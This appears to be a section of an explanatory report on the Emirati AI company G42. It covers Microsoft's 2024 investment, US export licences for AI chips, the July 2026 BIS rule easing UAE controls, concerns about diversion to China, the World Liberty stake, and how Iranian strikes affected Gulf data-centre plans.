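The minority stake in ByteDance was less of a security risk than the Huawei servers, because owning shares does not send chips to China. But if the shares only moved from one of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies to another, G42 had technically divested while its chairman still held the investment. Washington has since become more relaxed about such holdings. In January 2026 MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, took 15% of TikTok's American business in a sale that needed US government approval.

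### The deal of April 2024

Brad Smith of Microsoft signed the investment agreement on a visit to Abu Dhabi in early April 2024, two months after the summit in Dubai. Microsoft (2024) announced these terms:

- Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake, the size of which the companies did not disclose.
- Smith would join G42's board.
- G42 would move its data platform and other important infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and sell services from there to banks, hospitals and governments.
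- The two companies would support a $1 billion fund to train developers in the UAE and the wider region.

At a later stage, Microsoft planned to run some of its own applications in G42's data centres and use the partnership to reach customers in Africa and Central Asia. Smith said this could bring the cloud and AI to poorer countries "probably a decade faster". He also said Microsoft had received "strong encouragement" from the US government. According to Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*, The New York Times called the deal "largely orchestrated" by the Biden administration.

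The move to Azure mattered for security as well as sales. If G42's customers use Microsoft's cloud, an American company can check who they are and cut them off, which partly addresses the problem of remote renting. This safeguard doesn't cover computing that G42 sells elsewhere. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that G42 wanted, on its own or with other partners, 10 to 100 times as much data-centre capacity as the Microsoft agreement provided for.

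### An intergovernmental agreement between two companies

The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as an agreement "between G42 and Microsoft" that the companies developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft calls it binding and the first of its kind.

The companies have made little else public. They promise to follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, and to strengthen security across the infrastructure they share. UAE Preferred, a publication on business between the United States and the UAE, says the agreement ensures compliance with American standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data governance. Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot tell who carries out inspections, whether it covers data centres that G42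 builds with other partners, or what happens after a breach.

As Microsoft describes it, the agreement binds the two companies, and each can presumably hold the other to it. The US government could enforce it directly only if the text gives it that right. The government has more reliable powers outside the contract, since BIS can refuse export licences or put G42 on the Entity List whatever the companies have agreed. Microsoft can object in the boardroom or withdraw its cloud services, but either would hurt its own investment and one of its main partners in the region. Whether the agreement constrains G42 therefore depends heavily on Washington being willing to withhold chips.

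### Was it a good bargain?

The Biden administration mainly argued that somebody would build the Gulf's digital infrastructure and that it should not be Huawei. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it gave the UAE an alternative to the Chinese company (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). Raimondo told the New York Times that in new technologies "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". Supporters feared that refusing the deal would push the UAE towards China.

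Some at the Pentagon doubted that G42 would cut all its Chinese ties. In July 2024 two Republican House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, asked for a classified briefing and a formal intelligence assessment of G42's links to China's ruling party and army. *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024), by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that the UAE's president had recently been to China and described AI as an area for closer cooperation.

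American officials also argued about G42 in front of the Emiratis. At Sheikh Tahnoon's estate near Washington that June, Xiao gave a presentation on DeepSeek, then still little known, and warned that such work could soon threaten America's lead unless the United States cooperated with G42. Some of the Americans present dismissed the warning, and others agreed with it. Seven months later, DeepSeek's success shocked Silicon Valley. Xiao had been right about the company, but this did not show that G42 could be trusted with American chips.

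The Biden administration largely got what it wanted on the Huawei equipment. It is harder to determine whether G42 had passed technology to China, and a report on this appeared only after Biden had left office.

### The missile report

In 2022 American agencies obtained intelligence that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles, the Financial Times reported on 25 October 2025. The technology reportedly included software for optimising a missile's flight. This account comes from Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, which summarises Demetri Sevastopulo's Financial Times article, "China upgraded missiles using UAE technology, Biden spies said".

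The article left unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, calls G42's involvement "unconfirmed" but urges the US government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

Later versions have been less precise. The Senate Democrats' report cites the same article but says that G42 had provided "U.S. technology", whereas Middle East Eye and FDD do not describe the technology as American. The difference matters because the United States can control the re-export of its own technology but has much less control over software that an Emirati company wrote.

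G42 issued its categorical denial of military links in January 2024, so it was not responding to the article's details. G42 also says it changed course in 2022, which could be true even if the intelligence is accurate, since the transfer may have happened earlier. But the intelligence was already available when the administration encouraged Microsoft to invest, and officials who knew of it had debated how it should affect relations with the UAE. The safeguards they obtained were poorly suited to preventing this kind of transfer, because files can still be sent to Huawei after its servers are removed.

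The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026) raised the allegation again in July 2026, when BIS loosened the chip rules for G42.

### Microsoft in Abu Dhabi since then

The partnership has grown well beyond the original investment. Microsoft said its spending in the UAE would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, with over $7.3 billion of that, including the G42 stake, due by the end of 2025, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). Microsoft also plans to train a million people in technical skills. After the G42 investment, it announced an Abu Dhabi branch of its AI for Good Lab, a research group (The National, 2025).

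Microsoft and G42's largest joint project for the state is a cloud system for the government of Abu Dhabi, agreed in 2025. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement expects the system to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day, while G42 gives the figure as more than half a million in an otherwise almost identical announcement.

Microsoft also supports G42's digital embassies, according to *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable*, a G42 press release published by AAP. G42 markets both projects as sovereign, but a government that relies on Azure needs Microsoft to keep providing it.

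## What chips has the UAE obtained from the United States, and on what terms?

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and extended the restrictions to the UAE a year later. Officials feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Shortly before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of chips the UAE could buy. Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025. Two days later, Trump unveiled a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi far larger than the cap would have allowed.

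The two governments also had a preliminary agreement that, according to Senate Banking Democrats, would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year for five years. A fifth of them would go to G42, leaving most for the American companies that were to be the campus's main tenants.

### Five gigawatts

The UAE–US AI campus is to have five gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. G42 builds it and American companies help run it. The terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserve the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Both governments promised stricter checks on who the customers are. The site's main commercial attraction is its location, as nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of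 the UAE. Zanon (2026) notes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the finished campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners. It makes up only 20% of the campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, so G42 and its partners need tenants for the other four gigawatts.

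In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States across all industries. Its foreign trade minister said in July 2026 that the investment was ahead of schedule.

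The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 and had apparently not started up by mid-November. The target was once the third quarter, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. By September 2026 Khazna, the G42-backed developer of the campus, was aiming for the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the Saudi business daily Al Eqtisadiah. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave late October as the expected start. A newswire release on 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), described the first phase as "supposed to be live this year". A one-quarter delay is small for a project of this size, especially in a country under missile attack.

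### The licences of 2025

American companies got their licences first. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved exports to the UAE of chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, in addition to the equivalent of 21,500 that Microsoft had already brought in under Biden. Oracle was also among the American companies approved that autumn, but G42 was not on the list. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had "gold-standard" security to keep chips from reaching China and could safely own them as well as house them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

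G42 received its own US approval on 19 November 2025, for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42 (2025) called the approval a "pivotal transition from planning to deployment".

How much of a data centre do 35,000 chips fill? The preliminary agreement gives a rough figure for the power each one needs, since it paired 2.5 million chips over five years with a campus of five gigawatts:

5,000 megawatts ÷ 2,500,000 chips = 2 kilowatts per chip

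35,000 chips × 2 kilowatts = 70 megawatts

The 2 kilowatts should cover the chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment. On this estimate, the chips covered by G42's licence would use about a third of the first 200 megawatts. Using all 200 megawatts would take 100,000 chips, which is G42's share for one year under the preliminary agreement.

The estimate could be off, because the negotiators may not have matched the number of chips to the size of the campus. It is also unclear whether the licence counts processors or modules. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* refers to 35,000 "systems", and a GB300 module holds two graphics processors. If the licence counts modules, the estimate doubles to 140 megawatts, which is still less than the initial 200 megawatts that G42's Peng Xiao said in January 2026 the first deliveries would bring online. He was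 presumably including chips licensed to his American partners.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS then exempted a short list of buyers from licensing. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later.

BIS sorts countries into groups, which largely determine what an exporter can send without a licence. The UAE had been in groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict goods useful for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. BIS moved it from both to A:5, which includes India, South Korea and many European countries.

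That change alone would have freed most AI chip exports to the UAE. The rules require a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforces this only for certain country groups, including D:4, and for companies with parents in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. To keep control of chips going to the UAE, BIS added the country back to the chip rules by name. An exporter still needs a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

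The list also controls access to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing exception that covers some military, space and industrial goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
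| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | – |
| Other companies | No, but they can apply to join the list | No, but they can apply | – |

The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic, in which MGX owns shares, is not among them. The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees, so it is unclear whether TII qualifies.

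BIS set no limit on the number of chips a listed buyer may import. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days on a company's request to join the list, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Pentagon no role in that decision, although the department normally helps review export licences and some of its officials distrusted G42 in 2024. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year and estimates that this will save $950 in paperwork costs.

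BIS gives a short official justification for such an important change. It cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner since 2024, its export controls, and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, which presumably includes money the UAE has promised but not yet spent.

### Becoming an American company

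G42 and Core42 are due to lose their exemption on 6 April 2027. BIS explains that they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply for approval like anyone else. It does not define the phrase, which could refer to a company's place of registration, headquarters or ownership. The binding text is stricter than the explanation. It ends the exemption automatically on that date unless BIS issues a further notice, so G42 would need that notice to keep the exemption even if it had American owners.

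G42 had started to look for American shareholders by the time the rule came out. The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On 4 September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and mentioned a new company set up in the United States as an alternative, according to TNW. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

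Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but that has not been enough for Washington. Selling a majority stake would be a much bigger step for a company that the UAE's national security adviser chairs and the government uses for its own cloud. The adviser would have to give up formal control to keep buying chips, and the US government would have to trust an American owner to exercise that control in practice. A new American subsidiary would be easier for the Emiratis to accept, so it might satisfy fewer people in Washington.

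TNW argues persuasively that no company can finance a project of several gigawatts on permission that keeps expiring. Its claim that American ownership would end the problem is doubtful, since BIS can amend the list of American companies too. The expiry date also helps the United States by giving G42 a reason to behave well until at least April.

Saudi Arabia is the closest comparison. The Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for Humain, the AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, on the same day it approved the same number for G42. Humain plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. But the July rule didn't change the terms for Saudi Arabia, so Humain presumably still has to apply for licences, and it has no deadline for becoming an American company.

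### Will the chips, or their use, reach China?

Critics worry that the chips will be smuggled and, more often, that their computing power will be rented out. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports the fear that G42's computing power will end up leased to Beijing.

Smuggling is the easier of the two to guard against. The chips sit in large racks in known buildings, BIS has an export control officer in the country, and G42 would risk its entire supply by diverting a single shipment. A Chinese company cannot get around the rule by opening an office in Dubai, because BIS looks at where the parent company has its headquarters. But when chips are bought without a licence, BIS has no chance to ask questions before they ship, so it now depends more on inspections afterwards.

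The July rule adds few restrictions on renting access to the chips. It requires BIS to have approved every "end user" of the chips but has no separate provision for customers who only rent time on them. BIS left in place its other bans on certain uses and users.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under-secretary for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system meant to let American officials confirm that nobody is using the company's clusters in breach of export rules. He called it "unprecedented" and suggested extending it to other members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. This is a more serious safeguard than anything made public in 2024, but it would still struggle to detect a Chinese customer who uses a company in a third country as a front, since the name on the account would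 look harmless.

Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee also object to G42's role in designing the safeguards. That month the company announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" for handling American chips, and the senators' staff argue that this lets G42 shape the standards it will have to meet. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some commentary on the July rule "inaccurate". He argues that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

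American ownership would help with some of this, because US authorities could question and punish an owner in the United States, but it would not show them who was renting the computers.

### The World Liberty stake

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. At least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East and a co-founder of the business. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board. A few months later, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

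Senate Banking Democrats list ten decisions since then that favoured the UAE, including the chip approvals, and write that these decisions "raise the possibility" of pay to play. The decisions show a sequence of events and a clear conflict of interest, but they don't prove that the money led to the chip approvals. Nobody has made a formal finding of wrongdoing.

At the February hearing, Helberg replied for the administration that the accusation wrongly assumes the UAE got technology it could not otherwise have had, since the United States wants to export AI chips. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China. The Saudi licence gives his argument some support, because Humain received the same number of chips on the same day without a stake in World Liberty. But the Trump family also has property deals in Saudi Arabia, so the comparison is imperfect. Helberg was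 also speaking five months before the July rule, which gave G42 something that Humain did not get.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will then chair the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and will be able to subpoena records on World Liberty and the chip decisions. Overturning the July rule would be much harder, because it would take a law that Trump signs or that two-thirds of each house passes over his veto. Democrats have a better opportunity in G42's deadline of 6 April, three months after they take over. Hearings before then could make it politically damaging for BIS to renew the exemption without an American buyer.

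### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026, in which Iran attacked the UAE, helped the UAE in Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting started, and the July rule cites the Emirati contribution. Much of that rule concerns defence. It opens STA to the Emirati armed forces and lifts several restrictions on missile-related exports to the UAE.

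The same war weakened the UAE's claim to be a safe place for data centres. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of the site. Two people told Reuters the location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

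Emirati officials are revising the plan, according to The Straits Times. The first gigawatt is expected to stay where it is, with added protection, while the other four will probably go to sites around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside the mountains of the north and north-east. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review".

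It is harder to tell whether tenants will come. Khazna reports no drop in demand, and AI companies still want Gulf money, with MGX raising $49 billion for an AI fund in July. But OpenAI has scaled back Stargate projects in other countries, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity. He warned that they could end up with expensive property and no servers without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clarity on American rules.

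Spreading the campus out also makes the chips harder to track, because American officials would have more sites to check and some of the most protected ones would hold military data. The Emirati armed forces can now buy AI chips without a licence, while the monitoring system that Helberg described covers clusters that G42 owns.
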